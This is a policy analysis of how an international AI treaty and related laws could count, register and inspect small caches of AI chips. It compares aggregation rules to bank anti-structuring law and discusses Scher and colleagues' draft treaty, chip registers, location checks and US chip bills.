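Cash reports measure a flow, so an American bank adds up what a customer pays in during one business day and starts again from zero the next. A chip rule needs to measure a stock, meaning a running balance of what each holder has, because a server that a company bought in January can still train a model in July. A time window is useful only for tracking purchases.

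### A balance instead of a window

Suppose a company buys a standard server with eight H100s in January, another in August and a third the following February. It now has 24 chips, more than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Adding up its purchases over a day or a month would never give more than eight. Adding them up over 12 months, as a US car dealer does with instalments, would give only 16, which is not above the threshold.

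Purchases are still worth watching, because a seller sees a customer's orders but not its total holdings. If a new company orders two servers in its first week, the seller has a reason to ask how many chips it already has.

A holder's balance also has to fall when chips leave its possession. If a holder could remove a chip from its balance just by reporting it broken, hiding chips would be easy. Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until an international technical body has certified their destruction. A chip could then leave one holder's balance only if it was added to another's or its destruction was certified.

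Chips can be moved between counts, a problem a bank doesn't have once it has taken the cash. A holder with 24 chips in one building could drive eight of them away before an inspection and bring them back afterwards. The draft forbids rotating small stocks among sites "to defeat monitoring", which requires proof of a motive. With a register of serial numbers and locations, an inspector would find that eight chips were missing without having to prove why.

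A cloud customer owns no chips and buys only their time. Sixteen H100s running for two years do as much arithmetic as 160 running for 73 days, so a rule for cloud customers should add up computation over months rather than count chips on a given day. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) applies the banking term "structuring" to a customer who splits a large project into sub-projects that each fall below a reporting threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the same difficulty about limits on how many chips can connect to each other. Many small jobs could each stay within the limit and together exceed it, so the paper recommends such limits only alongside a count of total computing use over time.

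### The rule in symbols

Number the separate holdings of chips 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *hᵢ(t)* be the size of holding *i* on day *t*, in H100-equivalents. A link is a test that says whether two holdings belong together. Applying it to every pair sorts the holdings into groups. The balance of a group *G* is the sum of its members:

*S(G, t) = Σ hᵢ(t)*, over every holding *i* in *G*

If *S(G, t)* exceeds the threshold *T*, every holding in the group must be declared, however small. If no holdings are linked, each is its own group and the rule is a per-site threshold. If all holdings are linked, the rule compares the whole country's stock with *T*. Every practical rule falls between these two cases.

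Suppose firms A, B and C hold 10, 10 and 6 H100-equivalents, and any holding above 16 must be declared. If the firms are unlinked, none has to declare. If A is linked to B, their group has 20 and both must declare. Suppose B is also linked to C, but A and C have never dealt with each other. If each holding may belong to only one group, all three firms form a group with 26, and C must declare too. If groups may overlap, A and B have 20 together, B and C have 16, and C stays exempt. Overlapping groups are fairer to C, but they count B's chips twice, so the group totals no longer add up to the national stock. A drafter has to choose between these rules, because chains like this are common wherever firms and universities run joint projects.

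Under this formula, a holder who can make *k* groups look unrelated can keep *k × T* chips without declaring any. The rule's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to create another group that looks unrelated, which varies greatly with the kind of link the rule uses. Under a per-site rule, the holder has to rent another room. If only registered ownership counts, the holder has to register another company. If the test also covers people who cooperate, the holder needs another person who will keep the secret and not sell the chips.

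If the rule fails to link holdings that one person directs, the stock stays hidden, but if it links unrelated holdings, ordinary owners face inspections or have to move their servers.

### Possible links and their errors

Ownership is the easiest link to write into law, because company registers already record it. But the registered owner may be a stand-in. *Oversight for Frontier AI* suggests that laws requiring companies to disclose the people who ultimately own them could help with cloud customers who buy from several providers. Such laws depend on companies answering honestly. A rule based on ownership would also count too many chips together. A government may own every public hospital and university in the country, and a leasing company may own thousands of chips that it has never handled and cannot switch on.

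A common-control test adds together all the chips whose use is decided by the same person, even if they are registered to different owners. Baker and colleagues use this test in their definition of a large-scale stock. It catches chips registered to stand-ins, provided that someone can prove who gives the orders. But "control" of chips can mean several things. A landlord can lock the door, a technician can log in, and a tenant chooses the work that the chips do. A contractor who maintains one server for each of 30 clinics has the passwords to all of them. A test based on access would count all 30 servers as the contractor's, while a test based on who chooses the work would count each clinic's server separately.

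Sometimes several people cooperate with nobody in charge, like the groups that bought cold medicine for one producer. A rule can cover them by adding together the chips of people who act together. The nearest financial model is the EU's test for linked payments, which is based on similar origin, destination and purpose. Evidence for chips might include the same dealer, week of purchase, installer or source of money. But 20 laboratories that order through one purchasing consortium to get a discount would match on most of these, and careful conspirators would avoid them all. Such matches are a good reason to ask questions, but a poor basis for adding the chips together automatically.

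Adding chips together by location has the great advantage that an inspector can establish where they are by visiting. But it fails when a holder disperses chips across several locations, which is the reason for wanting an aggregation rule. It would also count unrelated customers' chips together, because commercial data centres rent out space by the rack and one hall may contain a single server from each of 200 customers. The rule would also need to define a location. A holder could get around a rule that counts by room by renting the room next door, while a rule that counts by campus would treat a whole university as one site.

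A network is the link closest to the danger, because scattered chips need one to train a single model. A rule could add together chips whose cables are fast enough for that, or only chips that are in fact sharing a job. An inspector can check cables, but a fast network can also join machines that never work together. Testing whether chips share a job is fairer, but the inspector has to examine the traffic or software, and a holder can disconnect the chips before an inspection.

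A rule can also require several links at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the American reporting rule of October 2023, which applied to clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. The government revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025. A provider could have avoided the rule by falling short on either condition. If either condition had been enough, avoiding the rule would have been harder, but many more harmless machines would have counted.

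### What the draft treaty joins

Scher and colleagues chose the wider design. Under Article II(16) of their draft, chips form a cluster if they share a location, have fast connections or share work. Connections are fast if their combined speed between servers is more than 25 gigabits a second. This is an aggregation rule because it doesn't depend on the holder's motives.

The definition's memory limit was added later. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from MIRI, where Scher works, explains that the original wording counted only speed, which left room to train a model across many small sites. The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. It matters most for slow chips with large memories. Seventeen chips with an H100's memory and a quarter of its speed have the computing capacity of only 4.25 H100s, but they now count as a covered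 cluster. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run over scattered sites. It raises the cost by making each cache smaller, but it doesn't add any caches together.

None of the three conditions mentions an owner, so unconnected caches stay separate even if one company owns them all. The commentary on Article V refers to interconnected chips, which suggests that the drafters meant the chips in a set to be linked. The definition's opening words, "any set of AI chips", could be read as covering chips anywhere, linked or not. On that reading, any 17 H100s in the world would make up a set, so every chip would be covered and the exemption for small stocks would exempt nothing.

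The bandwidth condition is ambiguous in a way that matters for small caches. It refers to the sum of the bandwidth between separate servers. Under a literal reading, 30 offices with ordinary connections of one gigabit a second might together exceed the threshold of 25 gigabits a second, even if they have never exchanged a file. But according to the commentary, 25 gigabits a second is faster than connections outside data centres. That comparison makes sense only if the figure applies to each connection, in which case the 30 offices are separate.

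Article V(2) lets stocks of less than 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody aggregates or networks them so that they meet the definition of a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. The ban on aggregation doesn't require adding up each owner's chips, because it relies on that definition, which doesn't mention owners. States must also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales so that they notice new clusters.

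A covered cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the exemption is for stocks of less than 16. Two standard eight-chip servers, the most likely cache, have exactly 16, so neither provision covers them. They need no declaration, but the conditions on rotation and use don't clearly apply to them either. In the commentary, 16 is the largest unmonitored size, so changing "less than 16" to "16 or less" would fix this small drafting slip.

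Article V(3) is the draft's counterpart to the American offence of structuring. States may not disaggregate, conceal or reassign chips "to evade this requirement", meaning the duty to gather covered clusters into declared facilities. Nor may they do so to cause a set of chips that would have been a covered cluster to stop being one. The first ban is a purpose test, but the second is less clear, because "to cause" may describe either an aim or a result. Suppose a firm sells eight of its 24 chips to pay its debts, and the remaining 16 are not covered. The sale breaks the rule if the result is enough, but not if the rule requires an aim.

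| Provision | Kind of rule | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| II(16): same place, fast links or shared work | Aggregation | What counts as one place; whether bandwidth adds up over many sites; any role for owners |
| V(1)(c): not so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible | Limit on dispersal, whatever the purpose | How many locations are too many |
| V(2): no aggregating or networking into a covered cluster | Aggregation, borrowed from II(16) | Whether "aggregated" means put together or added up |
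| V(2): no rotation to defeat monitoring | Purpose test | Whose purpose counts, and how anyone proves it |
| V(3): no splitting to evade | Purpose test | Whether a private owner's purpose counts; whether separate purchases are splitting |

Article V(3) has two serious gaps. First, it binds states and doesn't specify what happens when a private owner splits a cluster without the government's knowledge. A government would have to prohibit this in its own law. Second, the clause covers only the breakup of an existing cluster. An owner who buys 15 chips at a time and has each lot delivered to a different town never had a cluster to disaggregate. American structuring law avoids the second gap because it covers how a person arranges transactions from the start.

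Other articles limit the supply of chips for caches. Article VI provides for tracking new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. Read strictly, it would limit small private stocks to chips made before the treaty. Article V(6) requires notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips, with no minimum size. Under the commentary, however, states would make only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. The strict readings would bring the draft close to registering every chip that changes hands, while under the commentary dealers could keep selling servers one at a time with light supervision.

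### Shell companies, a university and a cloud reseller

Suppose a man sets up 60 companies, each with a different friend as its registered owner. Each company keeps 15 H100-equivalents in a rented office in a different town, on an ordinary internet connection. He controls all 60 companies, which together hold 900 H100-equivalents worth about $28 million at 2025 prices.

A university has 20 departments, each with one eight-chip server in its own building. The university legally owns all 160 chips, but each department paid for its server from its own grants and decides how to use it. A 100-gigabit-per-second campus network connects the buildings.

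The third case is a cloud reseller that leases 400 H100s from a finance company, houses them in one building, and rents eight to each of 50 tenants. Five of the tenants have agreed to train a model together. The rest have no connection with each other.

| Link | Shell companies (60 × 15) | University (20 × 8) | Reseller (50 × 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered owner | 60 groups of 15, none above | 160, above | 400 plus the finance company's other chips, above |
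| Common control | 900, above | 20 groups of 8, none above | 400 if the reseller controls the chips; 50 groups of 8 if the tenants do |
| Acting together | 900, above | 20 groups of 8, none above | 45 groups of 8 and one of 40, which is above |
| Same building | 60 groups of 15, none above | 20 groups of 8, none above | 400, above |
| Network capacity above 25 gigabits a second | 60 groups of 15, none above | 160, above | 400, above |
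| Actually sharing work | None above until the caches connect, then 900 | 20 groups of 8, none above | One group of 40, above |

Under the draft's definition, the university and the reseller both have covered clusters and the shell companies have none, because the definition counts chips together if they could readily work together now. The university's 160 chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in about 73 days if the departments pooled them efficiently, so it isn't absurd to count them. A single shell company would need more than two years.

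The best argument for leaving ownership out is that disconnected chips can't train one large model, and the draft already covers them once the man connects them. But connecting them may take very little time. If he moved all 900 into one building, they could reach the banned level in about 13 days, so inspectors would have less than two weeks to notice their use. MIRI concedes that the prohibition on linking small sites may not be enforceable, since the owner of a cache that inspectors find can deny that it was part of anything larger. A rule that counts the chips while they sit idle would give inspectors months or years to notice the growing stock.

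Control is the link that separates these cases most sensibly, though it is harder to apply than the table suggests. The total in that row is 900 only if someone has already traced 60 friends to one man. Even then, Baker and colleagues' version would not cover him, because their threshold is in the thousands. The university's total could change quickly. If its computing office took over administration of the servers, control might pass from 20 departments to one office, and the total would become 160.

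The reseller's building is above the threshold under any sensible reading, but the rule must still settle whose balance the chips count toward. Counting them toward the reseller's balance puts the site under monitoring, and counting them toward the tenants' balances as well reveals the group of 40. A chip may need to appear in two accounts, one for whoever holds it and one for whoever uses it, even though this is less tidy than assigning each chip to one account. Ansari points out that a provider's records cover only its own customers, so if the five tenants had rented from five providers, no provider would have seen more than eight chips.

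### Other ways to limit small caches

The simplest change would be to lower the threshold for each site, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. The man with 900 chips would then need 113 sites instead of 60, which would nearly double his rent and the number of people who might talk, but he could still do it. The change would be easy to adopt because the draft lets the head of the technical body alter the cluster size at once if waiting would be a security risk. The new size would last 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, at first the United States and China, extends it.

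Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft treaty, expects in *The Closing Window* that a lower threshold would make tracking both harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect that registering clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents would take two years. They rate none of the detection methods in their table as even somewhat useful for finding a single chip, and they give the time needed to register all single chips as "never".

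A yearly purchase cap, like the one in the abandoned US Diffusion Rule, lets an owner's stock grow. If each chip lasts five years, a cap of 16 H100s a year would allow a permanent stock of 80. Holding the stock at 16 would require a cap of about three a year, which would prevent anyone from buying a single eight-chip server. A cap also ignores chips that the owner already had. It is better for flagging buyers to review than for limiting how many chips they hold.

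An exemption ceiling for each owner addresses the stock directly. The per-site threshold would stay at 16, and a second threshold would apply to everything under one person's control, wherever it is, much as the nuclear ceiling applies to a whole state. The number can come from the training limits, on the draft's own assumptions about how efficiently the chips run:

| Ceiling for one owner (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations if the owner pools them in one building |
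|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 32 | 1 year |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 400 | 29 days |

A ceiling of 16 chips would give the strongest protection, but a firm with one eight-chip server in each of three offices would exceed it. A ceiling of 100 would spare most such firms, and anyone who pooled that many chips would still need nearly four months to produce a banned model. If inspectors can't count on noticing the pooling within that time, the ceiling should be lower.

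The two thresholds can have different consequences. Under the draft, the owner of a small covered cluster may have to move it to a monitored facility, which makes sense for chips that can work together at once. An owner who passes only the ceiling could instead file a list of addresses and keep the chips where they are. The university would lose very little by listing 20 servers. The man with 60 companies would have to reveal his total or break the law by staying silent. If an authority later proved that he controlled the caches, it would not also have to prove why he had split them.

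Someone with enough trustworthy friends can get around the ceiling, as with every rule about owners, because each friend brings a fresh allowance. The ceiling also depends on the authority knowing which chips exist, which is the case for registering every chip. Scher and colleagues considered registration but decided against it because they expect few stray chips to remain once states have catalogued the large clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report new ones. Yet they also think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China through illegal channels. Some of these must be in large data centres that inspectors would find, but even 100,000 would fill 6,250 caches of 16. Barnett stresses that a high overall rate of tracking does not remove the risk, because a small untracked share of a very large stock can be enough for a dangerous training run.

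Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give other reasons for tracking chips instead of sites. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and better distributed training methods let many sites act as one, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They doubt it is safe to exempt a data centre just because it has few chips, though the caches they worry about hold around 5,000 chips each, far more than 16.

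Registration would also make it easier to change the link used to count chips together. If a register records each chip's holder, location, seller and date of purchase, an authority can add up the same entries by owner, dealer or date, and can change the method when holders adapt. Without a register, the authority would have to choose a link before collecting any information.

A registration rule need not burden everyone with a gaming computer. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that its makers did not design for AI, so registering every chip could affect millions of homes. A minimum of one H100-equivalent, the level at which the draft would have states monitor sales, would exempt most consumer hardware and still cover a product that costs about $30,000. Owners already register cars that cost less. The minimum would miss large collections of weaker chips, which the memory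 limit catches only when they are in one place or connected.

Even a complete register would list the man's caches under 60 companies, with 15 H100-equivalents each. It might also show that all the companies were new, bought from the same dealer and had never sold a chip. Those facts would justify a visit, but they would not identify the man, and each of his 60 friends would have an explanation prepared.

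## Who would do the adding up?

Cash aggregation works because customers reach the financial system through a bank. A customer can split $27,000 into five deposits, but each one still goes to a licensed reporting intermediary, a third party that must identify the customer, keep records and file reports. Customers also have to keep returning to the bank, because a large amount of cash is hard to spend until a bank accepts it.

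No such institution exists for AI chips. A seller may deal with a buyer only once, and the buyer can then run the chips for years or sell them to someone the seller has never heard of. But several kinds of company handle chips along the way, and each could do part of a bank's job.

### From the factory to the second owner

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an authority could monitor production at these firms, or even halt it. Inspectors there could learn how many AI chips exist, but TSMC makes chips to order for designers such as NVIDIA and has little reason to know who will run them.

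NVIDIA knows its largest customers well. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, five of them accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. But NVIDIA often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so it may know the final customer only from what those firms tell it.

| Who | What it can see | Where its view ends |
|---|---|---|
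| Chip factory | How many chips it makes | The final buyers |
| Chip designer | Serial numbers and direct orders | Sales through server builders and distributors |
| Server builder | Which chips are in which server, and the first delivery address | Later moves and resale |
| Distributor | Its own customers and how they pay | Purchases from other distributors |
| Cloud firm | Its customers and the computing time they use | Chips that those customers own or rent elsewhere |
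| Data-centre landlord | Tenants, floor space and electricity use | What a tenant's locked racks contain |
| Private owner who resells | The next buyer | Everything after the sale |

Cloud firms are the closest equivalent to banks because they have continuing accounts with their customers and can measure what each one uses. They also see activity that doesn't appear in ownership records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset on who holds the world's AI chips, notes that most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they use.

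Reporting by a few firms would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Small caches are more likely to be in the remaining 29 per cent, where server builders and distributors would have to do most of the reporting.

Some of these firms may break the rules themselves. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over exports of NVIDIA chips to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Whatever the outcome of that case, someone inside a server company could falsify the records an aggregation rule depends on, so an authority would need to compare the server builder's records with the chip designer's and the customer's.

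Reporting would also burden honest customers. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that the new US export rules added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks. If sellers risked heavy penalties for missing a suspicious order, they would probably report too many, as banks do.

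### A register of owners

If five dealers each sell one server to the same man, none of them sees the total, just as none of the three banks did in *MacPherson*. Someone has to collect the records in one place. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for this, a "chip owner directory" run by an international group of governments.

The directory would begin at the factory, where inspectors would count the chips before following them through packaging and assembly. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's unique number to that owner. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen chips. An owner who had secretly sold a chip would be unable to show it.

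Holding owners responsible for missing chips gives them a reason to report sales. If a university sells a server with eight H100s and doesn't report it, all eight stay on the university's account, and it has to explain their absence at the next check. This incentive helps get chip sales reported, much as a legal duty makes banks report cash transactions. The incentive is weaker if the recorded owner is a shell company that someone can abandon along with its obligations.

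Shavit would exempt data-centre chips that individuals buy, as long as those chips remain a small share of the total. That is sensible for a system meant to catch very large training runs. For small caches it would leave a large gap, because one person could have 60 friends each buy chips under the exemption.

Chips already sold are another gap. In 2023, Shavit estimated that manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the plan needs, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. A new register would depend on current owners to declare the chips they have.

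### Checking where a chip is

Entries in a register may be false, so someone has to check them. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors can verify where chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately if they had access to the buildings.

The other method works remotely. Servers at known locations send messages to a chip and measure how long its replies take. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another computer at the chip's supposed location could answer in its place.

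Remote checks suit export controls, where an authority wants to know whether a chip has left the country, but they help less with counting small caches. Sixty offices in the same region could give much the same readings as one building, and Scher and Thiergart count it as an advantage that the method can reveal only a general location. A reading could confirm that a registered chip is roughly where its owner claims, but an authority would still need to know who owned the chips to add them together.

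Chips now in use were not built for this. In December 2025, NVIDIA stated that its processors contain no hardware tracking technology. It was then developing an optional program, now called Fleet Intelligence, that data-centre operators install on their own servers. At the program's general release in 2026, NVIDIA said that it sends temperature, power and error data to an NVIDIA service and groups machines by the location at which the operator enrolled them. For the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also checks cryptographically that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without that check.

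On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the program mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. NVIDIA would also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. Martin reported that the program then covered more than 100,000 processors. That is roughly half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

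Accounts differ on how the program would establish location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a method based on server data and reply times, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had specified neither the exact method nor a starting date. NVIDIA also hadn't announced penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

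Someone hiding chips would not install the program. That would matter less if nearly every other chip reported daily, because an authority with a register could look for the ones that didn't. Without a register, it wouldn't know which chips should be reporting.

### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make checks on exported chips compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

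*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader without legal training, quotes the bill's March text, which allows the security mechanism to be software, hardware or a physical measure. Options include estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to reply and periodically auditing the customer's site. Commerce would choose, and a single option would be enough. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits by moving chips, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

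The March version also contains the nearest equivalent of a bank's duty to report suspicious customers. Chip manufacturers would have to give the government any credible information that chips may have been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea reports that Commerce would also have to write rules on reporting unapproved movements and changes of end user. A register would need to record changes of end user. But Commerce could waive some of the requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

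Whether manufacturers can do all this is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, but put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review.

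By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The last congressional leader whose approval it needed then agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

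Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it won't require anyone to add up caches. It concerns whether chips exported from the United States end up in countries such as China, so a firm with 1,000 caches in Ohio would be outside its scope. Abroad, 60 sister companies could each pass an audit by showing 15 chips at an approved address.

The second bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants. The Senate had passed it by May 2026 and sent it to the House. It was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders approved for the defence bill in December. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate's text would give people who provide BIS with original information about illegal exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting platform within 120 days of enactment and investigate credible reports within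 60 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for reporting.

Informants could be particularly useful against small caches, because they may know what an inspector can't see. The accountant who registered 60 companies for one man knows that they belong together. Under the bill, the accountant could receive between $200,000 and $600,000 if the companies had obtained their chips through illegal exports and paid $2 million in fines. But the bill rewards only reports of export violations, not of a stock that someone bought legally and then split up within the country, so a chip treaty would need its own reward scheme.

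### How many chips have no known owner?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips of the most advanced kinds. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom it did not identify individually. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

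Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder. They suggest that "on the order of a million" chips would still be unaccounted for, which is a judgement rather than a count. A million H100s would fill 62,500 caches of 16. Many of the untraced chips may be in ordinary offices and laboratories whose owners have nothing to hide.

The figure of 15.7 million is less certain than the word "traced" suggests. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from its revenue and the average price of a chip. It then divides the chips among the large owners, using company statements and analysts' estimates of each customer's share of sales. For example, it puts Microsoft's share at about 21 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. It compares the results for some companies with their total investment spending. It puts the remaining chips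 in a category called "Other".

Nobody has matched the chips to owners by serial number. A one per cent error in the total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for more than 12,000 caches. Epoch AI also doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China, so its figures may assign some of them to the wrong owner. The method is good at showing which companies have the most computing power, but it can't show whether a particular thousand chips are missing.

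Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show which building they are in either. Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for very large sites. Its ownership data runs to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) announced estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. These estimates help to distinguish owners from users, but only among the largest and most visible companies.

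### What random inspections would find

An authority without a complete register could still inspect sites at random. If it visits one per cent of all candidate sites, it has a 99 per cent chance of missing any particular cache. A holder with *n* caches escapes entirely only if the inspectors miss every one, so the chance that they find at least one is:

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

The chance that at least one cache is exposed is about 10 per cent for 10 caches and 63 per cent for 100, so a holder who splits a stock into more caches is more likely to have one exposed.

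The formula assumes that every cache is on the authority's list of candidate sites, that inspectors choose sites independently and at random, that the holder cannot move chips out in time, and that an inspector always recognises a cache. If inspectors overlooked half of the caches they visited, the chance of finding at least one of 100 would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. Inspectors could not find a cache in a private garage if the list included only business premises.

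Inspecting one per cent of the list may also take a lot of visits. Sixteen H100s fit almost anywhere with a good electricity supply, so the list could easily have three million entries, and one per cent would then be 30,000 visits. If each inspector managed 200 a year, that would take 150 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites worldwide, had about 280 in 2021.

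What an inspector can conclude from a find is a harder problem, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits a single small cache. Suppose instead that the law also sets a ceiling of 100 H100-equivalents for each owner. Inspectors would then have to find seven caches of 16, 112 chips in all, and show that they belong to the same owner:

| Caches the owner has | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least seven |
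|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 63% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 87% |

Someone with 100 caches of 16 chips each would hold 1,600 chips, 16 times the limit, but random inspections alone would almost never prove it. With 1,000 caches, inspectors would probably find the seven or more needed to show that the limit had been exceeded, but these would look like unrelated small firms until someone discovered the connection.

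Inspectors would do better to treat the first cache as a lead. They can trace its serial numbers to the dealer, whose invoices may show who else paid from the same bank account. A register would make this quick and could also improve the choice of sites. If reports of odd purchases let the authority cut its list of sites to a tenth without dropping any caches, the same number of visits would cover 10 per cent of the list, and the chance of finding at least one of 10 caches would rise from 10 to 65 per cent.

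### Spreading a run over monitored chips

Inspectors could learn much more from one chip if it kept a record of its work. In Shavit's plan, each chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of part of the model being trained, at random moments about ten days apart on average. The owner would have to show which training run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors could then discover a forbidden run from a single fingerprint, which they could not do just by finding a legal cache.

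Under these conditions, an owner gains nothing by spreading a run over more chips. Take a forbidden run that needs 12,000 chip-days of work, meaning one chip for 12,000 days or 12,000 chips for one day. The owner has 10,000 chips in the register, and inspectors check 50 of them at random every month. Shavit's sampling formula gives these results, leaving aside the early part of a run, when its fingerprints don't yet prove a violation:

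| How the owner arranges the run | Share of chips in the run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips for 120 days | 1% | 85% |
| 400 chips for 30 days | 4% | 86% |
| 1,200 chips for 10 days | 12% | 98% |

The total amount of work is the same, so the chips still save about 1,200 fingerprints. Spreading the work leaves those fingerprints on more chips, so a random check is more likely to hit one. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer raises the owner's chance of escaping by less than five per cent, because fewer chips carry evidence but the inspectors come back more times before the run is over.

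The result holds only if every chip the owner could use is in the register, saves fingerprints and has the same chance of inspection. A chip in an unregistered cache has no chance of inspection, so an owner could defeat the system by moving the run there. Shavit would also exempt some chips from keeping records, because the burden would be too great for teaching and small-scale research. An owner could exploit that exemption by presenting many small caches as teaching equipment. The method also isn't ready for use, because researchers have yet to find a reliable way to verify an owner's account of how a training run produced a fingerprint.

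Several owners could also share a forbidden run. If ten companies each contributed 40 chips, an inspection of one company would cover only a tenth of the chips involved. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock, which requires far more inspections. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. With 10 million H100s in the register, catching nine out of ten runs at least twice that size would take 1.33 million chip inspections a year. That threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, slightly above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Shavit expects one inspector to check about 1,000 chips a year, so the system would need about 1,330 inspectors, nearly five times as many as the IAEA had.

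## Could an intent offence work against firms?

Registers and inspections can show where a firm keeps its chips, but not why it spread them out. In American banking, section 5324 makes it a crime to split up transactions for the purpose of evading reporting rules. Lawmakers could write a similar offence for chips, and recent cases against chip smugglers suggest how prosecutors would try to prove it.

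### A model offence

A chip version of the statute, modelled on the text in OpenJurist's *31 USC 5324*, could read:

> No one may, for the purpose of avoiding a duty to declare AI chips, (a) cause anyone to omit a required declaration or to make one that is materially false or incomplete, or (b) divide the purchase, ownership, location or use of AI chips among two or more people, places or dates, if the chips together exceed the threshold for declaration. It is also an offence to attempt this or to help someone else do it.

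The size condition in (b) departs from the cash rules, which cover "any amount". Without it, a firm that wanted 104 chips but bought 96 after reading the rule could commit a crime by obeying the limit. A customer who brings $12,000 to the bank and deposits $9,500 still has the other $2,500, whereas the firm has only its 96 chips.

The offence also depends on a reporting duty, and the United States has no general duty to declare AI chips kept inside the country. Such a duty would most likely begin in export law. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the think tank CNAS, includes draft additions to the export regulations that would create a notification requirement for AI chips.

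The case for an intent offence also depends on the duty being evaded. Suppose the law has only a per-site threshold of 16, and a firm with 32 chips in one hall moves half of them to another town to escape inspection. The firm has avoided a declaration, but two unconnected groups of 16 are less dangerous than one group of 32. It seems harsh to criminalise a move that the rule encourages. The case for an offence is clearer if each owner must also declare any total above a ceiling, such as 100 H100-equivalents. An owner above the ceiling only has to list its addresses, so its main reason to put chips in other people's names would be to hide the total.

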